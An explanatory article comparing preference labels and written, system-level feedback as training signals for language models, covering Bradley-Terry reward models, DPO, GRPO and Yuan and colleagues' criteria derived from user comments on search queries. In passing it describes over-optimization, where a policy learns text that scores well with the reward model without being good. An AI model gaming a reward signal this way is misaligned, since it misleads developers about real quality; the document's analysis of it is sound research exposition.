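# System-level written feedback and response-level preference labels as training signals for language models

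## What preference labels and written feedback tell a model in training

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It acquires most of its knowledge by predicting text from the internet. People wrote that text for many purposes, so a model that only imitates it has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers therefore train the model further on feedback about its own outputs. They usually use preference labels, which record which of two responses to the same prompt a person or another model judged better. Less often, they use written feedback, in which someone says in ordinary language what was wrong or what to do instead.

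Researchers call the model in training the policy and write it as π(y | x), a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Learning from feedback means changing the policy's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Some procedure must convert each judgement into a change in the weights, and procedures differ in how much of the judgement's information they preserve.

A search assistant turns a user's question into a search query, reads the results and answers. If a user asks, "My cat has been sneezing for a week and the vet says it's rhinovirus, what can I do at home?", the assistant might search for the whole sentence, when "cat rhinovirus home care" would probably find better pages. In *System-Level Natural Language Feedback*, Yuan, Cho and Weston (2024) sorted user comments on the search queries of internet-connected dialogue systems such as BlenderBot 2. Of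 these comments, 995 (19.38%) asked for more specific queries that used keywords instead of copying the question.

### From a preference label to a change in the weights

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the policy learns to imitate good example responses. The fine-tuned policy then produces pairs of responses, and graders label each pair. Using these labels to update weights requires an assumption about how the labels are generated.

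The standard assumption is that every response has a hidden quality, its reward r(x, y), which the grader perceives with some random error. She picks y1 over y2 when its reward plus error comes out higher. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show what follows if the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve). The probability of her choice then depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

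p(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and σ is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Nobody observes r, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. They commonly take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. For each labelled pair, with winner y_w and loser y_l, training lowers the loss

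−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the reward model scores the keyword query and the copied question equally, the loss is 0.69. If it learns to score the keyword query 3 points higher, the loss falls to 0.05, and further training on that pair hardly changes the weights. If it had started with the copied question 3 points higher, the loss would have been 3.05 and the change to the weights would have been large.

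The loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every response about the cat doesn't change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt. Preference labels can therefore rank the keyword query above the copied question, but they don't show whether either query is good. Zeng and colleagues point out that the reward estimate becomes unique once someone supplies the reward of a reference response.

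Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model as a stand-in for the grader. The policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The quantity to maximize is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model from which it started. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, so without the penalty the policy will learn to produce text that scores well without being good. The best-known algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update and trains another network, the critic, to predict the expected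 reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x), and then put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

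−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Each update raises the probability of the keyword query and lowers that of the copied question, and the update is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the policy could degenerate into poor text. DPO is simpler to run than the older method, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) caution in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it inherits the assumptions that one number captures the quality of a response and that the Bradley-Terry model correctly links those numbers to choices.

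Several later experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that drops the critic. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of responses, and each response gets a score. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Say the assistant tries eight queries for the cat question and two find a useful page. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the two good queries get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so training makes the two more likely and the six less likely. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the prompt then contributes no gradient apart from the KL term.

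### One comparison carries at most one bit

A preference label has two possible values. If the trainer expects one of them with probability p, the label carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. The maximum is one bit, at p = 0.5, and at p = 0.95 the label carries only 0.29 bits. The label cannot convey more than this about anything else, such as the grader's reasons or the query she would have typed herself. Ten thousand comparisons convey at most ten thousand bits, the size of a 1,250-character plain text file.

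In practice, a preference label carries less than one bit of useful information because graders disagree and make mistakes. Liu and colleagues also calculate how much a comparison adds to the estimate of a simple reward model. The amount grows with p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a grader prefers the first response, and with the difference between the two responses' features. Other things equal, a pair in which one response has a 95% chance of being preferred contributes about a fifth as much as an evenly matched pair.

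A one-bit preference label can adjust billions of weights because the pair of responses determines most of the update. In the reward model's loss, the two responses fix a line through the space of possible weights, and the label determines which way to step along that line and, together with the current scores, how far. The keyword query is shorter than the copied question, has no question mark, and leaves out the vet. The label applies to all these differences together, so only further pairs in which they vary separately can show which of them the grader cared about.

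*Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) makes the same criticism without calculating bits, arguing that a judgement that A is better than B gives little information about how good either is or how to improve them. A five-star rating can carry somewhat more information, up to 2.3 bits, and a full ranking of four responses can carry up to 4.6. A written comment isn't limited to so few bits, and one drawn from a thousand equally likely comments carries about ten. The extra information is useful only if the comment is right and training gets that information into the model's weights, and neither is guaranteed. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) acknowledges that simple formats are often easier to collect and to train on.

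### What a trainer can do with a written comment

Neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor GRPO can directly use a user's written feedback, such as "Use keywords, don't paste my whole question in." There are three main ways to turn such feedback into a weight update.

The most direct way to use a comment is to rewrite the output. A language model receives the prompt, the faulty query and the comment, and produces a refinement, here perhaps "cat rhinovirus home care". The policy then trains to produce the refinement y′ from the original prompt, with the ordinary loss −log π(y′ | x). The comment never reaches the policy, so if the rewriting model misunderstands it, the policy learns the misunderstanding. A trainer can also pair the refinement with the original output and treat the refinement as the winner. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) trains on such pairs with DPO, so its written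 feedback ends up as synthetic preference labels. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) reports that learning from human-written feedback gave better results than training on demonstrations alone, and needed less data. This is encouraging, but it doesn't compare written feedback with preference labels.

Another way is to derive a score from the words, an idea that predates today's language models. In *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (2017), a network uses a person's comment on one image caption to classify every phrase in each new caption the model produces for that image as correct, wrong or not relevant. These classifications provide extra reward, so one comment yields scores for many outputs. *Text2Grad* (2025) has GPT-4o write a critique of a summary and mark up to two phrases that improve the summary and up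 to two that harm it. Applied to the cat query, such marks might identify "the vet says" as useless. Unlike a single score for the whole query, the marks show where the fault is, but they omit the reason for it.

A trainer can also train the policy to predict the user's comment. The policy is given the conversation, including its own query, and learns to produce the user's reply f, with the loss −log π(f | x, y). Yuan and colleagues describe this as an auxiliary target that accompanies the original task. It needs no rewriting model or scoring scheme. However, the policy can become good at predicting "you copied my question" and still copy questions, because the loss does not directly make the copied query less probable. The loss can improve the queries only through the weights that the two tasks share.

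Putting the written comment in the prompt changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Context distillation trains the model to behave the same way when the comment is no longer in the prompt.

### Form and scope

Feedback varies in scope as well as in form (a number or a sentence). It can concern one response, one trajectory (the full sequence of actions and observations in a task with several steps) or the system's behaviour across many inputs. Form and scope are independent, so the search assistant can receive either form of feedback at any scope. The 40% below is invented for the example.

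| Scope | Number | Words |
|---|---|---|
| One response | A grader prefers "cat rhinovirus home care" to the copied question. | "Use keywords, don't paste my whole question in." |
| One trajectory | The assistant searches four times and answers wrongly. Score: 0. | "The first search copied the question and the next three barely changed it. Switch to keywords once a search fails." |
| The system | 40% of last month's queries copied the user's question. | "The assistant copies questions into the search box whatever the topic. Queries should consist of keywords." |

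A preference label belongs by definition in the top left cell, and a written criterion for the whole system belongs in the bottom right. An experiment that compares them changes both form and scope. If the written criterion does better, the reason might be that it is written, or that someone looked at a month of queries instead of one. Separating these explanations requires a condition from another cell, such as written comments on single responses. Most experiments stay within one row and vary only the form, so their results don't directly measure the effect of scope.

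A label can also change behaviour outside its scope, because the policy uses the same weights for every query. For example, a label about a cat query can alter how the assistant searches for tax rules. This spread is sometimes intended, since a few thousand labels on varied topics may teach the assistant a general habit of using keywords without anyone stating it. But the spread is hard to control, and Stephan and colleagues object that ordinary training on labelled examples does nothing to keep behaviour unchanged where the feedback does not apply.

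People use "system-level" to mean different things. It can mean that feedback applies across inputs, as in the bottom row of the table. It can mean that feedback covers all the steps of a task, though "trajectory" is the clearer word for that. It can also mean that feedback applies across components. BlenderBot 2, for example, has one module that writes the search query and another that writes the answer, and a user who gets a wrong answer sees only the second module's work. Feedback such as "The answer was wrong because the search module copied the question" is system-level in this sense because it assigns the fault to a component, even though it is based on a single conversation and may cover just one input.

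Yuan and colleagues, who introduced the term "system-level" for written feedback, used it for feedback that applies across inputs. Their feedback consists of criteria that human experts derived from clusters of users' comments, each about a single response. The criteria are broad because they combine many comments, so no user had to judge the system as a whole. Stephan and colleagues study feedback that is general from the start. One person writes one sentence about future behaviour, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." That sentence applies to an unlimited number of emails, and the model has to work out which ones.

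## The case for preference labels on single responses

A model can learn rules from preference labels without anyone stating them. These include rules that are easy to state, such as avoiding emojis in work emails, and rules that no grader has ever consciously formulated. The grader only has to choose, and each choice goes straight into a loss, without a rewriting model in between that might misread it.

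### What a comparison asks of a grader

*Bridging the Gap* notes that rankings tend to be easier to collect than numerical scores, and that reducing a complex output to one score can be an ill-defined task. Choosing between two short search queries is quick, but comparing long answers takes more time because the grader has to read both. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people took 419 seconds for each comparison of long answers about source documents. Comparing answers still takes less time than writing them. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) report that graders took about six minutes to compare four answers to a question, while writing one answer took about 15 minutes.

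Graders can also compare things they would struggle to describe. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot a program can't easily check. A reader may know which of two stories is livelier without being able to explain why.

Figures on agreement give this some support. CH-Wang and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. On 100 items that all four graders judged, kappa was 0.47 for the choice between two answers, while agreement on exactly which passages were good or bad, and why, was negligible. Part of this gap comes from the task, since graders were free to leave faults unmarked. When Wu and colleagues asked about three defined types of error, however, graders agreed more on those than on overall comparisons. People seem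 to agree about reasons mainly when they are told which reasons to look for.

Comparisons are also easy to combine. If each grader picks the better response 70% of the time and the graders err independently, a majority vote of three graders is right 78% of the time, and a vote of five is right 84% of the time. Written comments are harder to combine because someone must first decide which of them make the same point. But voting doesn't remove errors that graders share, such as a weakness for flattery.

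Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 40,476 comparisons from three to five independent judgements of each pair of responses, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They kept the three closest judgements for each pair, dropped pairs where those three differed by more than two points, and averaged the three judgements for each remaining pair. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.47 before filtering and 0.89 after. The unfiltered figure is probably a better guide to how much people agree, at least on long and difficult answers.

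When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers can train on the result of that check instead of on preference labels. Wang and colleagues point out that these developers still stress the need for human feedback in other domains. Language models now supply many of the preference labels. Nikulkov (2026) writes in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that the labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares ways of choosing which pairs to label, and uses a large language model as the judge to reduce costs.

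### Learning to avoid a fault that nobody has named

Suppose the search assistant sometimes copies the user's whole question into the search box. No grader has remarked on it, but when one query copies the question and the other doesn't, graders prefer the other 55% of the time. In any single pair, different considerations can easily outweigh this one. Over n such pairs, the 95% interval around the observed rate is about ±1.96 × √(0.25/n). Setting this to 0.05 gives

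n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384

With 384 pairs and an observed rate of 55%, the interval runs from 50% to 60%, so the preference is barely distinguishable from chance. Even if the true rate is 55%, the observed rate will be lower about half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. Detecting the preference four times out of five requires about 780 pairs.

A pair is informative only if exactly one of its two queries has the fault. If the assistant copies 10% of questions, independently for each query, 18% of pairs are informative, and collecting 384 of them takes about 2,100 comparisons. For a fault in 1% of queries, it takes about 19,000. If both queries always share the fault, no pairs are informative.

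The calculation also assumes that copying varies independently of other differences, such as length. If differences in copying and length are correlated at 0.8 across pairs, a regression needs roughly 1/(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 2.8 times as many pairs to separate their effects.

Preference labels can correct a fault that nobody has tested for or even suspected, such as copying the question into the response. Each pair changes the reward model slightly, and consistent changes accumulate while unrelated ones tend to cancel. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the result. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if graders prefer responses that don't copy the question 55% of the time, the reward difference is log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. With β = 0.1, the factor exp(r/β) in the optimal policy cuts the odds of copying by about 7.4 times. Other things equal, an assistant that used to copy half of its questions would now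 copy about 12% of them. A slight preference among graders for something undesirable grows in the same way, which can lead to over-optimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls.

### Reading general rules back out of the labels

If labels on single responses contain general rules, a researcher should be able to recover them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) do this in *Inverse Constitutional AI* by compressing a set of labels into a short list of written principles, called a constitution. A language model sees one labelled pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". An algorithm groups the proposals by meaning and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the labelled pairs, and the algorithm keeps those that predict the labels best.

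In one test, GPT-4o used principles derived from 65 human-labeled pairs in the AlpacaEval dataset to label 65 other pairs. It matched the original labels about as often as it did without principles, since it already shared most of the graders' preferences. In a harder version, every label was reversed, so the principles had to describe preferences mostly opposite to GPT-4o's own. GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed labels with the principles and 27% without them. With 324 pairs for each stage, the figures were 61% and 34%. So 65 labels can be enough to convey general preferences that a model doesn't already have. But the principles were far from a complete account of those preferences, since reversing GPT-4o's unaided choices would have matched about 73% of the labels in the smaller test.

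Findeis and colleagues also found rules that graders probably never followed on purpose. In about 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a website where people vote between two models' answers, a principle that favours overly long responses matched 57.1% of the votes to which it applied. The 95% interval is about ±1.4 points, so chance is a poor explanation. In AlpacaEval, the same principle matched 52.2% of roughly 520 pairs, but the interval of ±4.3 points includes 50%.

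In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turn each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active features, on these differences. It learns 32 features, each a recurring kind of difference, and about four are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words after seeing examples. A regression then estimates how much each feature shifts graders' choices, controlling for length.

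Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. A few differences that people can name therefore account for much of what a reward model learns from labels. In one dataset, graders had also explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

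Neither method shows that a grader chose a response because of the feature. Movva and colleagues add that this limitation matters less for training, because a model can learn a feature whether or not the feature caused the grader's choice.

Once someone finds a bad rule in preference labels, they can correct the labels. In LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, and the pairs that showed this most clearly often compared a proper refusal with an unsafe answer. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 of these pairs. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on a set of safety questions, up from 8.9%, with no loss of overall performance. The original labels had conveyed a harmful general rule effectively, and the researchers recognized it from a written description.

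### Adding reasons without free text

The main objection to preference labels is that they leave out the grader's reason. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume she wanted small classes rather than a name earlier in the alphabet, but the standard Bradley-Terry model treats both explanations as equally plausible. A similar ambiguity arises in one dataset that Movva and colleagues analysed, where an emphasis on sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Three quarters of the graders described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even where it is relevant.

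A trainer can answer this objection by collecting more scores instead of comments. Wu and colleagues had graders mark three types of error in answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. They trained a reward model for each type. The first scores parts of sentences, the second scores sentences, and the third scores the whole answer. They then used PPO to maximize a weighted sum of the three scores, assigning each score to the end of the text it covers. The weights give the developer some control. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the answers by about a third but also made them somewhat less accurate and complete.

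Training on overall preferences reduced factual errors but made the model write more irrelevant text than before. Training on separate scores reduced factual errors further without increasing irrelevant text. Its benefit for overall quality is less certain. Of 200 questions, graders preferred the answer from the model trained on separate scores on 61 (30.5%) and the answer from the preference-trained model on 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. Chance could easily produce a margin this small. The policy was T5-large, a small model by current standards.

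CH-Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea to a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. Graders highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. Marking up two answers this way and then comparing them took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than the comparison alone. Llama then rewrote one disliked passage at a time, and each pair of consecutive versions served as a preference pair for training. The resulting model reached an Elo rating of 1634 from human judges, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary comparisons, which corresponds to winning about 73% of head-to-head comparisons.

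This experiment changed two things at once, because the rewriting supplied new text as well as more detailed feedback. Ordinary comparisons are most useful in large numbers, but the experiment used 277, fewer than the 384 needed to measure a single preference to within five percentage points. Like Wu's experiment, it varied the form of the feedback and kept the scope at single responses.

Ordinary labels can provide some of this detail by themselves. A reward model normally learns to score only the finished response. Nikulkov adds two terms to the model's loss, one that pulls the score at each token towards the final score and one that pulls it towards the score at the next token. When a 32-billion-parameter model was given only the first half of each response, its accuracy at picking the better one rose from 60.1% to 88.9% with these terms. Its accuracy on complete responses hardly changed.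 In a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the mistake. Such scores locate an error but don't show what kind it is.

Graders can also score whole responses on several qualities. The public dataset HelpSteer2 has separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (*Steerable Pluralism*, 2025). *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes HelpSteer2 as one of the few datasets with good human scores of this kind. It adds that larger datasets get their scores mainly from GPT models, whose biases the reward model can inherit.

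Separate scores require someone to choose the qualities first. Scores for correctness and verbosity won't identify copied questions as a fault if no score covers copying. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that defining suitable types of feedback for a task takes "non-trivial manual effort". CH-Wang and colleagues had three people write comments on 100 responses, then sorted the comments into themes to produce a list of 20 reasons to like a passage and 19 to dislike one. Their checkboxes therefore depend on earlier written feedback.

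Wojtowicz and colleagues use a language model to choose the qualities. It proposes reasons for preferring each option in a sample of choices, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy in moral dilemmas. In two preregistered experiments with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, a preference model restricted to these dimensions predicted people's choices better than one restricted to random dimensions. Predictions could improve further when participants corrected written statements of what the model had inferred about them. The experiments tested predictions of individual choices and did not involve training a policy. For responses written by language models, the named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines, so most differences between such responses remained unnamed.

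## The case for turning many comments into criteria for the whole system

Users' comments are a good source of qualities that a scoring scheme should cover. For example, one user asks the search assistant to use keywords, and another types out the query he had hoped for. Each comment concerns a single search, but together they point to a recurring problem with the assistant's queries. A developer can address it with the criterion that a query should rephrase the question and keep its important keywords.

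Yuan and colleagues favour this approach mainly because comments are scarce. Earlier methods used a comment only to correct the response that prompted it, and often assumed that every training example came with one. Real users comment on few responses, but a criterion drawn from those comments applies to all the others. Comments can also reveal a fault sooner than preference labels do. In the earlier example, detecting a fault that affected 10% of queries took about 2,100 comparisons. A user can name the fault directly in a comment, so a developer needs only enough comments to be confident that the complaint is common.

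### From 19,000 comments to seven criteria

Yuan and colleagues used FITS, a dataset of conversations between people and internet-connected dialogue systems. Users marked outputs as satisfactory or not and wrote comments on what was wrong. Yuan and colleagues did not train on the corrected answers that users sometimes supplied, because users seldom provide them in practice. The researchers sought to improve BlenderBot 2, whose search and answer modules each have their own policy.

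A small network turned every comment into an embedding. The k-means algorithm then sorted the embeddings into a fixed number of clusters, five about search queries and ten about answers, by placing each in the cluster with the nearest centre. Two experts each read 50 comments from every cluster, at about 30 seconds per comment, and then met for an hour to merge overlapping clusters. The reading and meeting took 14.5 person-hours. Reading all 19,082 comments at the same speed would have taken one person about 159 hours.

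| Module | What users do in their comments | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Suggest a query | 2,715 | 52.9% |
| Search | Suggest an edit, such as shortening the query or using common words | 996 | 19.4% |
| Search | Ask for specific keywords instead of a copied question | 995 | 19.4% |
| Search | Point out that the query is irrelevant | 429 | 8.4% |
| Answer | Explain again what they want | 3,702 | 26.5% |
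| Answer | Complain that the answer misses the question, is irrelevant or tells them to look it up | 2,260 | 16.2% |
| Answer | Point to a search result that has the answer | 2,255 | 16.2% |
| Answer | Tell the system to use the search results | 2,130 | 15.3% |
| Answer | Call the answer false or unsupported by the search results | 1,572 | 11.3% |
| Answer | Ask for a more specific, accurate or complete answer | 1,309 | 9.4% |
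| Answer | Object to "I am not sure" or "I don't know" | 582 | 4.2% |
| Answer | Complain about repetition or rudeness | 137 | 1.0% |

The experts derived seven criteria from these groups. A search query should rephrase the question while keeping its keywords, be specific, use common words, and be concise. An answer should draw on the search results, be concise and relevant, and sound confident.

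Turning comments into general criteria loses much of what users wrote. More than half of the comments on queries propose an actual query, and a general criterion can't retain a suggestion like "search for cat rhinovirus home care". Likewise, about 43% of the comments on answers either explain the user's request again or point to a particular search result. Rare complaints also disappear. For example, no criterion mentions rudeness.

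A criterion can also be broader than the complaint behind it. Users objected that the system kept opening with "I don't know", and the resulting criterion forbids that opening altogether. But a user who dislikes it when the answer is in the search results may still want it when the answer isn't there. The criterion therefore overgeneralizes somewhat even before training.

### Training on the refinements

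GPT-3.5, the refiner, rewrote 1,000 unsatisfactory queries and 1,000 unsatisfactory answers. Its prompt contained the conversation, the unsatisfactory output and the criteria, plus the search results if the output was an answer. A quality checker, a classifier trained on users' binary labels, then filtered the refinements. Yuan and colleagues set its threshold so that about 80% of the outputs it accepted in validation were satisfactory. They fine-tuned each policy on the accepted refinements and 1,000 satisfactory outputs, without giving it the criteria.

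They also used the criteria to design metrics. For instance, a query's non-copy rate is 1/BLEU-4, where BLEU-4 is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the query overlaps with the user's message in sequences of up to four words. An answer's groundedness is its overlap in two-word sequences with the closest search result. GPT-3.5 rated qualities that are harder to count, such as helpfulness, and its ratings matched the majority vote of three people on 80–88% of the 50 items checked for each quality. The overall metric, satisfaction, is the percentage of outputs that a classifier predicts users would find satisfactory.

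On the test split, satisfaction with search queries was 8.8% for the original policy, 12.9% after training on satisfactory queries alone, and 29.0% after training on the refinements as well. On an "unseen" split, the figures were 3.2%, 7.4% and 17.2%.

The metrics for copying and length got worse. The average query grew from just under three words to between five and six. Average BLEU-4 overlap with the user's message, the measure of copying, rose from 0.05 for the original policy to 0.36 after training on satisfactory queries alone, and adding refinements lowered it only to 0.26. The comparison with the original is a little unfair, because a three-word query contains no four-word sequence to match. Yuan and colleagues consider the original queries too short to find the right pages, which suggests that conciseness was a poor target for this system.

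The results for answers, again on the test split, include two further variants:

| Search policy | Answer policy | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 34.9 | 22.0 | 32.4 |
| Trained | Original | 40.9 | 29.8 | 35.2 |
| Trained | Trained on satisfactory answers | 41.7 | 31.5 | 27.8 |
| Trained | The same, plus refinements from 200 individual comments | 44.5 | 36.2 | 32.4 |
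| Trained | Satisfactory answers plus refinements from the criteria | 55.7 | 44.5 | 43.2 |
| Trained | The same, with a human comment on each answer added to the refiner's prompt | 61.2 | 47.8 | 43.8 |

Better searching raised satisfaction with the answers from 34.9% to 40.9%, even though the answer policy stayed the same. Poor queries had therefore caused some of the bad answers, which is a reason to sort comments by component.

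### How much the criteria contribute

The rise from 41.7% to 55.7% shows the effect of adding refinements, not of the criteria, because GPT-3.5 could also have rewritten the answers without them. When Yuan and colleagues tried this at the refinement stage, 61.5% of the refined queries were satisfactory with no criteria and 62.7% with all four. For answers, the figure rose from 74.1% with only a basic instruction on tone and length to 77.0% with all three criteria.

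These differences are small. If each condition had used an independent sample of 1,000 cases, chance alone could have produced a gap of about four points. But the conditions shared the same cases, so the margin of error may be narrower. The criteria did change the refinements in the intended directions, raising the groundedness of answers from 34.7 to 39.0 and their helpfulness from 81.4% to 86.6%. Confidence had little room to rise, since 99.6% of the refined answers already avoided the forbidden phrases.

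A small change in the refinements could still have a large effect on the policy. When Yuan and colleagues gave the refiner a human comment on each answer as well as the criteria, satisfaction with the refinements fell from 76.5% to 74.6%, but satisfaction with the trained system rose from 55.7% to 61.2%. The refinement scores are therefore a poor guide to what a policy will learn from the refinements. The experiment should have included a policy trained on refinements made without criteria, but it did not.

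The satisfaction metric has its own weakness, because the model that produced it probably also filtered the training data. Yuan and colleagues describe training one checker for queries and another for answers, and they report satisfaction according to "our trained satisfaction classifier", but they don't confirm that this is one of those checkers. If it is, the same classifier selected the refinements for the training set and then scored the policy, so learning the classifier's errors would raise the policy's score. Helpfulness was scored by a different model and also rose, from 31.5% to 44.5%, but that model was GPT-3.5, which had written the refinements.

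The F1 score, which here measures word overlap with a reference answer, gave the opposite result, falling from 29.7 to 26.9 when refinements were added. Yuan and colleagues explain that many reference answers came from BlenderBot 2 after a user had guided it, so the metric is biased towards answers that resemble the old system's.

To check this, they had two people compare 100 pairs of answers from policies trained with and without refinements. A policy won a pair only if both preferred its answer; otherwise the pair counted as a tie. The policy trained with refinements won more often, which supports the explanation. However, it won no more than 44 of the 100 pairs, so its advantage was less clear-cut than in the satisfaction scores.

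To show what happens when comments are scarce, Yuan and colleagues took the first 200 unsatisfactory answers and had each refined using only the comment on it. The resulting policy did much worse than the one trained with the criteria, but it also had far fewer refinements to learn from. Compared with training on satisfactory answers alone, 200 comment-based refinements added 2.8 points of satisfaction and 1,000 attempted criteria-based refinements added 14.0, which is 1.4 points per hundred in both cases. Gains usually shrink as data grows, so the equal rates don't prove that the two kinds of refinement are equally good, but the number of refinements could explain the whole difference. The experiment therefore supports the argument that criteria let a developer repair answers nobody commented on. It gives little reason to think that a criterion repairs any one answer better than a comment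 does.

Individual comments also remain useful when criteria are available. Adding them raised satisfaction by 5.5 points on the test split and by about six on the other two, although comments written by GPT-3.5 brought no consistent gain. Both conditions used written feedback and differed only in its scope. The improvement makes sense because the criteria leave out much specific information, such as which search result held the answer.

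Yuan and colleagues didn't train any of these policies on preference labels, although they could have used each unsatisfactory answer and its accepted refinement as a pair for DPO, or trained a reward model on the binary labels. The study therefore can't show whether criteria work better than preference labels. It does show that the two forms of feedback can work together, because users' binary labels selected the examples and filtered the refinements. BlenderBot 2 was small even for its time, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A stronger policy might gain less from GPT-3.5's rewriting.

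### Yes-or-no principles for a reward model

Criteria can also be built into a reward model, which brings them closer to ordinary preference training. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) converts written comments into principles that a response either satisfies or doesn't, such as "code readability: no". The comments come from HelpSteer3-Feedback, which has 40,821 prompts with two responses each. Up to three people wrote a paragraph about each response.

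DeepSeek V3, a large language model, read each comment and listed the principles it applied. For every principle, it had to quote supporting words from the comment and answer yes, no or partially. Wang and colleagues discarded a principle if the quoted words weren't in the comment or the answer was "partially". They also discarded "helpfulness" as too general. Then they kept a principle only if each of the other annotators had raised one with a similar embedding. Mostly because of this last step, the number of principles fell from about 1.2 million to 100,000, or 33,000 if matching principles from the three annotators are counted once.

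The remaining set contains 1,414 distinct principles, each occurring about 23 times on average. Three volunteers compared 126 of the principles with the original comments, and their majority verdict agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases. A strict filter like this protects against one annotator's quirks, but it also discards faults that only one annotator noticed.

The reward model receives a prompt, a response and a principle, and learns to answer Yes or No. Its reward is

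r = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If P(Yes) is 0.5, the reward is 0. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 give rewards of 2.2, 2.9 and 4.6. Under a plain yes-or-no reward, three responses that all satisfy the principle would each score 1, so GRPO would learn nothing from them. With the graded rewards, the average is 3.2, so training favours the response that scored 4.6 and discourages the other two.

The main baseline is a Bradley-Terry model trained on preference labels for the same prompts and responses, so the experiment is a fairly direct test of whether the form of the feedback matters. Both kinds of feedback began as judgements of individual responses or pairs, and nobody assessed the system as a whole. RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the benchmarks in the table, test whether a reward model can identify the better of two responses, judged mostly by correctness.

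| Training | Principle used in testing | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | None | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes-or-no labels for helpfulness only | Helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Yes-or-no labels for many principles | Accuracy of information, throughout | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Yes-or-no labels for many principles | One chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

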